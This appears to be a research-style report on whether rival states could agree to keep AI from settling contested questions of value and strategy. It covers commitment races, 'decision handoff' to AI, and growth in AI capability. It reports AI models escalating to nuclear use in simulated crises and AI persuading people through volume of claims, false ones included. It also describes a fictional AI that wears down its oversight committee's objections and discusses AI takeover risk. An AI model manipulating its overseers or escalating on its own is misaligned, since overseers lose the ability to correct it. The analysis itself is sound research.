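# Enforcing a deferral of philosophical decisions by AI when rivals compete

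## What would be deferred, and who proposes it

Deferral of philosophical decisions is a proposal for governing advanced AI in which AI systems would not settle consequential questions of value, rationality or grand strategy until humans are better able to judge the answers. Some supporters want a long period of reflection first, while others want human enhancement, meaning higher human cognitive ability by biological or technical means. Whatever ends the wait, a government or company that defers may lose ground to a competitor that doesn't.

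Suppose two rival states, A and B, each own an AI system far better than any human adviser at forecasting, negotiation and mathematics. Each government asks its system whether the state should use irreversible technical means to bind itself to fight, in any future dispute over resources, rather than accept less than a stated share. Both systems answer yes, with arguments that no official can fault. A's government decides to wait until people understand the question better, while B's government follows its AI's advice. From then on, A has to bargain with a state that cannot yield. A's citizens may reflect for fifty years and come to understand much better when such commitments make sense, but B's commitment will already have settled much of what they were reflecting on.

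A cannot simply check whether B's AI was right, because people who have thought hard about the question disagree about what would make it right. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Dai finds the wish to bind oneself puzzling, at least for someone who cares only about the real world and is sure there is just one. The later self has learned more, so he asks why the earlier self should overrule it. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni answered that the later self also has different incentives. In his example, which is an old one, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert who promises to pay on reaching a cash machine. Once there, the traveller does better by keeping the money, and a driver who foresaw this would have left him behind. Dai and DiGiovanni both know all the facts of the story, so no experiment would bring them to agree.

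### Philosophical decisions

DiGiovanni calls the ideas behind such disagreements "wisdom concepts". A concept qualifies if our views on it bear on what it means for a decision to be a catastrophic mistake, and if nobody can clearly and objectively verify those views as more or less correct. Decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) meets both conditions. So do the standards for rational belief when evidence runs out, the right way to act when unsure which moral theory is true, and the standards for judging philosophy itself.

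From here on, a "philosophical decision" means a consequential choice that depends on contested questions of value, rationality or grand strategy and has no agreed test of correctness. B's decision to bind itself is an example, but whether a vaccine works is not, because a trial can answer it. Economic policy falls somewhere in between, because a bad policy can look good for years but a country can usually recover from it. Grand strategy is included because, although strategies do succeed or fail in the world, the results of the highest-level choices, such as whether to race for a technology or bind the state forever, are seen only once and too late to serve as a test. Dai has come to think that humans are as bad at this kind of strategy as they are at philosophy.

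DiGiovanni gives a reason not to let AI systems work out the wisdom concepts themselves, even though they will soon think faster and better than people do. The first systems that people rely on will start with some attitude towards these concepts, and that attitude will shape what their successors conclude. Developers can confirm that a system is capable wherever answers can be checked, and they can see that it hasn't tried to seize power. But neither observation shows that, where answers can't be checked, the system starts from attitudes its makers would endorse on reflection. If it doesn't, more thinking by the same system may only carry the error further. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question rather than a proven danger, which seems right, because nobody has shown that the system's attitudes will differ from those its makers would endorse, or has a method for showing that they won't.

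Many of these choices are also not urgent in themselves. B had no need to bind itself that year, and the question became urgent only because B thought A might bind itself first. When each side fears this, both have a reason to cut their thinking short. The result is a commitment race, in which each side is under pressure to bind itself before others do.

### Who settles a decision

Settling a decision means determining its outcome in practice, regardless of who formally approves it. This definition draws on the distinction between trust handoffs and decision handoffs in *Types of Handoff to AIs* by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. A trust handoff has happened when AI systems could ruin you if they chose to, and you are relying on them not to. A decision handoff has happened when AI systems make decisions on their own, or do so in effect because a human approves whatever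 they recommend.

Kokotajlo explains decision handoff with the example of a child king and his Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, and he could overrule the vizier at any time. But an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or ban the new religion would study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's. The same test can be applied to AI. If a forecaster would do better by studying the AI than by studying the officials, the AI is settling the decision, even if B's parliament votes to adopt the bargaining policy.

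A second illustration comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues. By July 2028, in one of its two endings, an American AI system called Safer-4 obeys a human Oversight Committee. The system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection. Whenever members objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, they ended up agreeing, and the objection had wasted everyone's time. Nobody in the story breaks a rule, and an agreement that required only a human signature would permit everything that happens.

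Conversely, an AI system could be trustworthy and still be the wrong party to settle a question of value. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be trustworthy in the sense that she is perfectly honest, obeys every order and would step down when asked, but still be the wrong person because her values or appetite for risk would take the organisation somewhere the board doesn't want to go.

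Readers of *Types of Handoff to AIs* raised two difficulties that matter for any deferral. One described an "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings and analyses that an AI wrote. State A might wait in good faith and still drift into this position, since its officials will keep asking the AI for advice about everything else. Another reader objected that both kinds of handoff come in degrees, so without a stated line nobody can say definitively whether one has occurred. Kokotajlo accepts this and treats them as yes-or-no only for ease of communication. That is good enough for discussing scenarios, but two governments accusing each other of a breach would need a more precise definition.

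### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, is the main source of the proposal. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes him as known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency. He had pressed his concern for years before he named it. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) already offered it as a reason to worry about AI even if everything else about the technology goes well.

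The opening premise of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* is that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. Dai then looks for ways in which a world with advanced AI could arrive at those answers. At first he could think of three, and others later suggested two more:

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
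2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding what good philosophical reasoning is, well enough for an AI to do it and to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.
3. The AI takes its philosophy from humans, for instance by working out what idealised versions of them would conclude.
4. Humanity stops and reflects, perhaps for thousands or millions of years.
5. The AI is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from the people who oversee it, and enough of those people care about getting philosophy right.

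Dai argues that each of these looks hard, and concludes that, without luck, a world could build AI that does what its owners ask and still lose much of the future's potential value.

A commenter called Shmi objected that saying "there are only so many ways" usually reflects a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways people had found, and that when people work on a problem for a long time and find only difficult approaches, this is some evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi granted this but offered a counterexample from physics. Soviet physicists rejected an approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical flaw. Elsewhere, the approach produced the most precise theory in physics, though the flaw is still there. By analogy, AI might also go well without its foundations being repaired. Another commenter said that philosophy good enough for a pretty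 good future may be much easier than philosophy good enough for the best one. Dai conceded a significant chance that humanity gets lucky in this way, but he didn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should count on it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put most of his hope in corrigible AI with careful overseers, though he said he was very uncertain. Dai replied that competition undermines this approach, because firms that sell AI must satisfy their users, and most users won't be careful about philosophy. He added that an AI might corrupt its overseer's values just by asking questions, and that nobody knows how it should proceed if its questions do harm. Shah thought people would face many of these dangers even without AI, and that an AI could help with them.

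This stemmed from a disagreement about whether AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. Dai expected that it would, because humans who don't understand philosophical reasoning can't build a machine that is good at it. Shah suspected that the gap might shrink instead, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so there is more room to improve. Dai has since allowed that philosophy might speed up more than science, because science has to wait for experiments. If Shah is right, it makes sense to build the AI and use it to think through philosophical problems. If Dai's original view is right, building it makes the problem worse, because technology would advance faster than our understanding of how to use it wisely.

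This explains the plan that people associate with Dai. In a later online exchange, an interlocutor summed up his first choice as a pause in AI development together with human intelligence enhancement. Dai did not correct the summary and went on to discuss fallbacks. The pause stops the new powers from arriving. Enhancement, which is likely to take decades, is supposed to produce people who can answer the hard questions, or at least tell when an AI has answered them well. The plan needs both parts because a pause alone would give people more time but leave them just as confused, and enhancement alone would probably come too late.

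### How much is at stake

Dai and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made rough estimates of the problem's size in 2021, in the comments under Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Dai guessed that people will lose "easily >50%" of the total potential value of the future by failing to deliberate correctly. He had in mind people who never recover from bad ideas, and people who fall for persuasive nonsense and then ask their AI systems to lock it in.

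Christiano guessed at a loss of about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses, because communities that reason badly tend to lose out to others, but would do little about most of the hard ones. He still rated the whole problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, though it received perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the investment.

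Both men were guessing, but their figures still show the range of opinion, since even the optimist expects to lose about a fifth of everything. The figures estimate the total loss from bad deliberation. A deferral would prevent only the part of that loss that more time can prevent, so neither figure measures its benefit.

A secure and comfortable pause might even damage the human reasoning it is meant to give time to. Dai himself raised the possibility that human reasoning got as far as it did only because of competition, and that societies without competitive pressure drift into worse habits of thought, much as fashions drift. Christiano saw little evidence for permanent decline of that sort. Dai agreed that direct evidence is hard to find, but pointed to the decline he saw around him.

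Christiano's main worry about the easy failures was the ability to lock in a poor view. He preferred a narrow remedy, "paternalistic" restrictions on some classes of binding commitments that AI might make possible. Such restrictions would have covered B's commitment while leaving most other uses of AI alone.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have given the best-known account of how people might use the time. They propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people work out their values before taking irreversible steps. Dai took the figure of thousands or millions of years from an interview with MacAskill, though he wasn't sure who first suggested it. He thought it fairly likely that the work needs at least a hundred years, and saw little strategic difference between that and the longer figure. Christiano pictured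 ten years or more, up to perhaps a generation, and doubted whether even that was realistic. Unlike the long reflection, a deferral among rivals would have to begin while they can still hurt each other, and part of its purpose would be to keep a long reflection possible.

### Capability deferral and decision deferral

"Let AI wait" can mean either not building AI systems able to settle philosophical decisions (capability deferral) or having such systems but keeping those decisions with humans (decision deferral). Dai's pause is a capability deferral. Christiano's scenario is closer to a decision deferral, because highly capable AI already exists in it. He favours decoupling, in which AI systems compete on people's behalf while people deliberate separately about what they want.

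Under capability deferral, A and B both stop before they build an AI whose advice on permanent commitments would tempt them. They also give up its other uses, since such a system would probably be good at medicine and engineering too. Under decision deferral, they keep those benefits but have to resist the AI's advice on a short list of questions for as long as the deferral lasts, while it gets better at explaining why they should stop resisting. An outsider would have to check what engineers build under capability deferral, and whose judgement determined an outcome under decision deferral. B could hand that judgement over to its AI without installing any new chips.

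Kokotajlo's distinction shows another drawback of decision deferral. He thinks trust handoff tends to come first and decision handoff later, possibly much later. Decision deferral tries to stay in the period between the two. People continue to settle the great questions while AI systems may already be able to take over, so this depends on those systems being trustworthy. Capability deferral avoids that dependence. Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to hand off trust while it is still dangerous, then keep humans in the loop long after they have become a hindrance. He isn't confident of this, and he notes that his comparison with the chief executive gives a reason to withhold decisions even from a trusted AI.

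Some people reject deferral of either sort because they expect AI to judge better than humans do. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future and that locking in present human values would be a catastrophe, according to Forethought's summary of an interview with him. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he grants that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, and claims only that AI is reasonably likely to do philosophy well.

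### Two games the rivals might be playing

Whether A and B can wait together depends on what each would do if it were sure the other was waiting. Defection here means letting AI settle a deferred decision, openly or in secret, while others wait.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Suppose that a state reacts faster and wins more disputes if it lets its AI settle its strategy. Each government then has a reason to defect by letting its AI decide, either to gain an advantage over a rival that waits or to keep up with one that doesn't. Both end up with strategies that no human understands, which neither wanted.

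In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if, and only if, the others do. Suppose both governments fear their own AI's answer, because a permanent commitment based on it could be a catastrophic mistake for the state that makes it. Each would then most like both to wait, and would most fear waiting alone. Neither needs the threat of punishment to keep waiting, but each needs good evidence that the other is still waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence isn't enough, because a state that knows its rival is waiting still gains by defecting. Something also has to make defection less attractive.

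(The bargaining commitment has a twist that fits neither game. If both states bind themselves to incompatible demands, both lose badly, so a state that learns its rival has already bound itself may do best to give way. Game theorists call this chicken, and it is what makes going first attractive.)

Timing affects both games. Lead time is how long the front-runner could stand still before a rival catches up. Detection lag is the time between a party stopping or defecting and others learning of it. If A's lead time is much longer than the detection lag, A can wait and still have time to respond when B defects, but if the lead time is shorter, A may find out only after B has overtaken A.

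Which game the governments are in also depends on what they believe about AI. Leaders who share Dai's fears have a reason to wait for their own sake, so two such governments are probably in an assurance game. Leaders who expect AI to be competent but see an advantage in moving first are nearer to a prisoner's dilemma. A government persuaded by Adelstein is in neither game, because it would hand the decision over even without rivals and would be content for everyone else to do the same. A has to guess which kind of government it faces, and B has a strong incentive to claim that it shares A's fears.

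## Choosing which decisions to defer, and what waiting costs

Philosophical decisions differ widely in what a government loses by waiting. Some could wait ten thousand years with almost no loss, while a month's delay on others might permanently ruin a state's bargaining position. A deferral that treated them all alike would probably fail because of the urgent decisions, and the ones that could wait would then no longer be deferred either. Whoever designs the arrangement therefore has to assess each decision separately.

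### Four questions

For each decision, the designer can ask:

1. Does moving first pay?
2. Can a late mover recover?
3. Does the gain come from a better answer, or merely from having an answer?
4. Would a wrong answer show up as a visible loss?

The first two answers show how much A would lose by waiting while B goes ahead. If moving first gives an advantage and a late mover can't recover, A can hardly risk waiting unless B waits too.

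The third answer shows whether AI contributes a better answer or only speed. Sometimes a state gains because it picked some answer before its rival did. A coin toss might then have served almost as well, so the rivals lose little by agreeing that nobody will answer yet. If the gain comes from a better answer, a state that waits gives up a real benefit.

The fourth answer shows whether anyone will notice a mistake. An army with a bad supply plan loses battles and changes the plan, but a country that is wrong about who deserves moral concern may never suffer for it. Time for reflection is worth most in cases like the country's, because nothing else would prompt it to reconsider.

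### Commitment races

Binding commitments do badly on all four questions. Kokotajlo explains why in *The Commitment Races problem*. He writes that agents who choose only by expected consequences, and so don't care how a situation came about, are both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, because once a threat is in place, yielding leaves them better off than resisting. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first sets the terms. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

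Suppose A and B have to divide a resource worth 100, and a fight would leave each with 10. If neither is bound, they might settle on 50 each. But if B has bound itself to fight rather than accept less than 80, and A learns of this, A can either accept 20 or fight and get 10. It takes 20, and another thirty years of studying bargaining theory wouldn't improve that choice.

More study might even have put A in this position. Kokotajlo defines "first" by what agents have learned about each other when they choose, not by clock time. Each agent yields to the commitments it knows about at that point. If A keeps investigating B, it will sooner or later discover or predict B's commitment, and will then have a reason to yield. A could have avoided this by ending its investigation earlier and binding itself. Information that would help someone deciding alone can therefore hurt an agent that faces a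 rival.

Two agents would both benefit from learning more before either commits, yet each gains by committing a little earlier than the other. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and the pot grows each time one of them passes, but each does better by grabbing it just before the other would.

So the race rewards settling on a theory of rational choice quickly, even if the theory is bad. B would still get its share of 80 if its AI settled for a crude theory at eleven and A's AI found the correct one at noon.

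If both sides hurry, they may commit without knowing of each other's commitment. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. They meet years later and end up in all-out war.

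The two standards can recommend very different divisions. Suppose B can have its full 100 points as long as A takes no more than 50, and beyond that B loses two points for each extra point A takes. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If A judges fairness by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B by the Nash solution, A asks for 67 and B for 100, and each considers the other's demand grossly unfair. Economists have studied both solutions for decades, but no experiment could settle which one is fair.

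One objection is that a clever system would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the system is under pressure to commit before it is clever in the relevant way, because a system that waits to become clever loses the race. Another objection is that brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, which no human can do, and that it may be harder to retaliate against. Besides, people in lawless places do behave this way. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and labelled his claims "weakly held".

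The advantage may be smaller than the pure theory predicts, because B's commitment influences A only if A can verify it. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, AI systems that emerge from large-scale training may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even a system that had rebuilt itself to be readable could have tampered with its surroundings beforehand. Early systems might therefore be superhuman at most things and still poor at making believable promises. Simple automatic devices are easier to verify, because an outsider can understand the device without understanding the mind that installed it. The Soviet Union presumably built nuclear controls that sensor readings alone could trigger, and B's "irreversible technical means" would probably be similar.

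The first mover also gains only if the other side yields. Unlike Kokotajlo's agents, voters and generals don't ignore the past, and a country known to fight over an insult is a poor target. Binding oneself first therefore seems to give a real but narrow advantage. But fear that a rival will commit first is enough to start the race, so restrictions on binding commitments would have to apply to both sides at once.

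### What delay costs in space

Almost everything humanity might ever own is outside the solar system, so what to do with it may be the largest philosophical decision. Postponing this decision also loses the least value. Christiano estimated that each year of delay loses society about a billionth of the value. At that rate, a century of reflection would lose one ten-millionth of the total, and a million years would lose 0.1%.

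Each year of delay might lose about a billionth of the future's value, though that figure is a rough guess. At that rate, if reflection recovered a tenth of the 10% loss that Christiano expects from "hard" failures of deliberation, it would justify waiting ten million years. If the yearly loss were a thousand times larger, the same gain would still justify waiting ten thousand years.

However, this is the cost when everyone waits. A may lose much more if it waits while B launches. If two ships travel equally fast, the one that launches ten years earlier arrives ten years earlier, even after a journey of many millennia, and under a first-come, first-served rule it gets everything. Christiano accepted that speed may matter at first for claiming nearby stars under such a rule, but he thought the world would probably abandon the rule before anyone set out. A commenter also suggested that the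 duration of journeys lasting thousands of years might vary by thousands of years, so launching a few decades late would be a small handicap.

Deciding who owns distant resources is thus separate from deciding how the owners will ultimately use them. The second decision can wait almost indefinitely, but only if the ownership claims are secure. In the same discussion, the commenter pointed out that some ships would travel to places from which they could never communicate with the others, which would end any joint deliberation. If attack in space is about as strong as defence, rivals might also destroy the resources they are fighting over.

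Both dangers are reasons to agree on claims before anyone leaves. But how to divide the cosmos is a philosophical decision, and a treaty would require making it sooner. Christiano found it hard to see how people could understand the situation well enough to agree on a division directly. They might instead agree on a process of deliberation that would decide the division later and could cope with surprises. A and B would then decide who gets to take part and leave the shares undecided.

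### Whether AI judgement gives an edge

In grand strategy, the third question is largely empirical. If an AI adviser has better judgment than a cabinet, a government that refuses its advice on war and peace is at a disadvantage. The best evidence that an AI might have better judgment comes from forecasting.

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark for AI systems. Its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI then, and the platform projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human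 forecasters* reports.

According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, parity here means that the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. He regards the tournament wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that the systems compensate through speed. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week, so it can look up past frequencies where a person has to guess.

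One Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, another forecasting firm, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, but acknowledges that this could be luck. Firms with losses had less reason to talk to journalists, so these figures are weak evidence of what a typical user would earn.

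A government choosing a strategy needs to know how likely war is if it mobilises, compared with if it doesn't. Conditional questions like this are harder than ordinary forecasting questions, and AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems about a year ago. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute's experts believe the systems are improving but still trail the best superforecasters. Nobody can score most of these conditional forecasts, because the government takes only one of its options and never sees what would have happened under the others.

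Governments are already using AI forecasting, though the evidence for it is unsettled. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government, and that one of Preseen's founders said he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. Worries like his could push a cabinet to rely on AI before anyone has shown that it helps.

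#### Simulated crises

Studies of AI in simulated crises are less encouraging. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models faced a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably, sometimes to the nuclear level.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

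No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. This is mildly good news for commitment races, since threatening first helps only if the other side yields, but it would be terrible news if both sides had already bound themselves.

Time pressure reversed the results. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models, because its opponents learned to exploit its restraint. In games with a deadline, it escalated suddenly and to extremes, and won six of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its matches without a deadline but only two of six with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But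 a race imposes deadlines, so a government that tested its AI adviser in calm conditions might find that the adviser behaves differently in a crisis.

Payne also reports that credibility on both sides sped up conflict, but this finding rests on very few games. Two copies of Claude, each highly credible to the other, reached nuclear use on turn 4, while two copies of GPT-5.2, just as credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

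Payne's models played only each other, so the games can't show whether a president would have done better. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, has the same limitation. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying the country the model was advising and the wording around the problem. Each model received every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 responses in total.

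In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The most relevant result for a deferral is that all five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, even though the runs differed only in the order of the options and the model's randomness. A government that asked twice would often have received different recommendations.

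Jensen and colleagues didn't grade the answers because there were no correct ones. They also cite earlier work in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Newer models may well be steadier than those studied. But for now, AI has been shown to be faster than people and close to them in ordinary forecasting, but not better at choosing a strategy. A government that waits on grand strategy therefore gives up less than the headlines about forecasting suggest, provided it still uses AI for forecasts.

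#### Dai's later view

For years Dai hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so that they could guide people through the transition to more advanced AI, but he has come to put more weight on strategy. In February 2026, he wrote in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that an AI that was good enough at strategy might recognise that it was too dangerous for AI systems to keep improving themselves, and might help people arrange a pause. He has also suggested that if there is no pause, competence in strategy may matter more than competence in philosophy.

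Dai's reason is partly that the goal looks more attainable. Developers get little real-world feedback on either grand strategy or philosophy, and have to rely on human evaluators for both. But people have a clearer idea of what good strategy looks like. Grand strategy also builds on lower-level planning, which developers already know how to train. Dai warns that the effort could backfire if the systems are not aligned, because better strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

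A reader objected that plenty of humans already see why building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. This seems right about the present, though an adviser that rival governments both trusted might supply some of that power. Dai's idea also conflicts somewhat with deferring grand strategy, since he hopes for advice on that very subject. A and B could ask their AI systems whether to pause and still decide for themselves. But if neither government could evaluate the argument it received, the AI would in effect have made the decision, even if the advice was right.

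### Persuasion

How far AI may go in changing people's minds is a philosophical decision too, because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A party defects if it lets its AI persuade without limit while others are still working out the limits. There is strong evidence that this would give it an advantage.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human or AI.

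The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, but AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained for about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

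The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the human pace and length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at its normal pace and length and 12 when limited, and across conditions the number of claims predicted the change of opinion very well. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, and the false ones persuaded them about as well as the true ones.

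In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one. The participants were volunteers in paid online studies who talked to strangers about low-stakes matters. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

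Moving first helps when a vote is near, and a late mover can mostly recover afterwards unless the voters have already done something irreversible. The first mover gains by having more to say, whether or not it is true. Competition corrects only part of the damage, because the loser of an election sees that it has lost, but people who have been persuaded of something false mostly don't notice.

The finding also matters for officials who consult an AI about a decision but make it themselves. Limiting the AI's advice to the length and speed of a human's might remove much of its persuasive advantage with few drawbacks. Nobody has tested this on officials, who would consult the same system for years, and the AI in the study was instructed to persuade.

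### Separating strategy from values

It would be convenient to let AI handle strategy while people decide questions of value. A state with a bad strategy loses to its rivals, and either it or they learn from the loss, but bad values may never cause a loss that anyone can see. Christiano's decoupling depends on a split of this kind.

The split works reasonably well for forecasts and operational plans. An AI can estimate that a blockade has a 12% chance of leading to war, and officials can decide whether that is too much. It works less well for overall strategy. GPT-5.2's four defeats in Payne's open-ended games look like bad strategy if it aimed to win, but it did rather well if it aimed to avoid nuclear war even when that meant losing territory. Payne suspects that its training had given it something like the second aim. The games count as defeats either way, so we can't tell from the score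 whether the model had poor judgement or different priorities. Pre-emption raises the same difficulty, because we can't learn from a record of victories how many foreign civilians a state may endanger to make its own citizens safer.

Decision theory is also hard to split this way. A state that refuses to give in to threats will sometimes suffer for it, and no one can tell from its losses whether refusing was a mistake or a sound policy that happened to meet a stubborn opponent.

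In unfamiliar situations, people may not know what they want their AI to pursue. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the AI would then have to keep asking them for clarification, so they would have to deliberate while still competing. Meanwhile, the rival has a strong incentive to use persuasive AI to influence them. Competition also tends to produce less familiar situations over time, so these consultations would probably become more frequent.

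Competition can also reward the wrong values. Suppose A treats its AI systems as beings that may deserve moral concern, and so limits how it copies, modifies and deletes them. B sets no such limits and gets cheaper labour. If these systems can suffer, B profits from doing something terrible. B could later change its laws and end A's economic disadvantage, but that wouldn't undo the suffering. Deferring the question of AI systems' moral status can therefore itself cause harm, and people still have to decide how to treat these systems in the meantime. Modest precautions would probably be inexpensive for A, which could relax or extend them as understanding improves.

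The values given to successor AI systems are more urgent. A developer can't leave them blank, because every system it trains will have some tendencies. A company that settles the question quickly can release its next system sooner, and a subtly wrong set of values may sell as well as a right one if the system remains useful. Later systems may then inherit the error, which was DiGiovanni's concern, and people can correct it only if the systems let them. Unless a developer decides not to build the system, it can come closest to deferral by building one that accepts correction and leaves the large questions open. That is still a choice about values, but people can revise it.

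### Ranking the seven decisions

The table below ranks the seven decisions by the advantage of not waiting, from greatest to least. The order is this report's own judgement, and some placings could easily change. Binding commitments would rank lower if AI systems turn out to be bad at making believable promises. Claims on space resources rank low because nobody can yet send a ship to another star. They would rank much higher if somebody could and the rule was still first come, first served.

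| Rank | Decision | Does moving first pay? | Can a late mover recover? | Where does the gain come from? | Would a mistake show up as a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binding commitments and the decision theory behind them | Yes, if rivals believe the commitment and yield | Hardly | Having an answer | Only when commitments clash, and then too late |
| 2 | Grand strategy, including pre-emption | Sometimes decisively | Not after a decisive defeat | Partly a better answer, partly speed | Often, but only once; errors of value may not |
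| 3 | Values given to successor AI systems | Yes, through earlier release | Only if the systems accept correction | Having an answer | Probably not |
| 4 | Limits on persuasion | Yes, when a vote or decision is near | Mostly, unless something irreversible has happened | Volume and speed | In part |
| 5 | Claims on space resources | Later, under first-come rules | Not for stars that others hold securely | Having an answer | A lost claim would; an unjust division would not |
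| 6 | Moral status and treatment of AI systems | Slightly, through cheaper labour | Economically yes; past suffering remains | Having a convenient answer | No, it may show up as a profit |
| 7 | Final use of distant resources | No, once claims are secure | Yes, almost fully | A better answer | No |

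## Judging whether one actor can hold back alone

If B refuses to wait, whether A should wait anyway depends on how long the deferral must last and how quickly it uses up A's lead time. A capability deferral uses up a month of lead for every month of waiting, while a decision deferral may use up almost none.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose A's best AI systems are three months ahead of B's when A stops building better ones. B catches up after three months and keeps going. If capability on some measure doubles every four months, B's systems improve eightfold in a year while A's stay the same. A started ahead by a factor of about 1.7, so B finishes the year ahead by a factor of nearly five.

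Human enhancement is likely to take decades. At the same rate, twenty years would bring sixty doublings, or a factor of about a billion billion. The trend isn't reliable over so long a period, but even if progress slowed a great deal, A would lose its lead very early in the wait.

The four-month figure comes from work on time horizons by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months, using a stricter standard of 80% success. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave roughly four months in *When AI builds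 itself* (June 2026). The choice of doubling time matters a lot, because an actor that pauses for a year falls behind by a factor of about 17 if the doubling time is 89 days, but only about 3.3 if it is seven months.

METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best systems had reached by the spring of 2026. The four-month doubling time therefore describes the recent past fairly well, but whether it still holds is a guess. The tasks are also mostly software work with checkable results. A system that can handle projects eight times as long isn't eight times as good at bargaining, and nobody has published a trend for how quickly AI improves at philosophical decisions. So the factor of eight is a reasonable guide to how fast a rival pulls away, but not to what the rival could do with its advantage.

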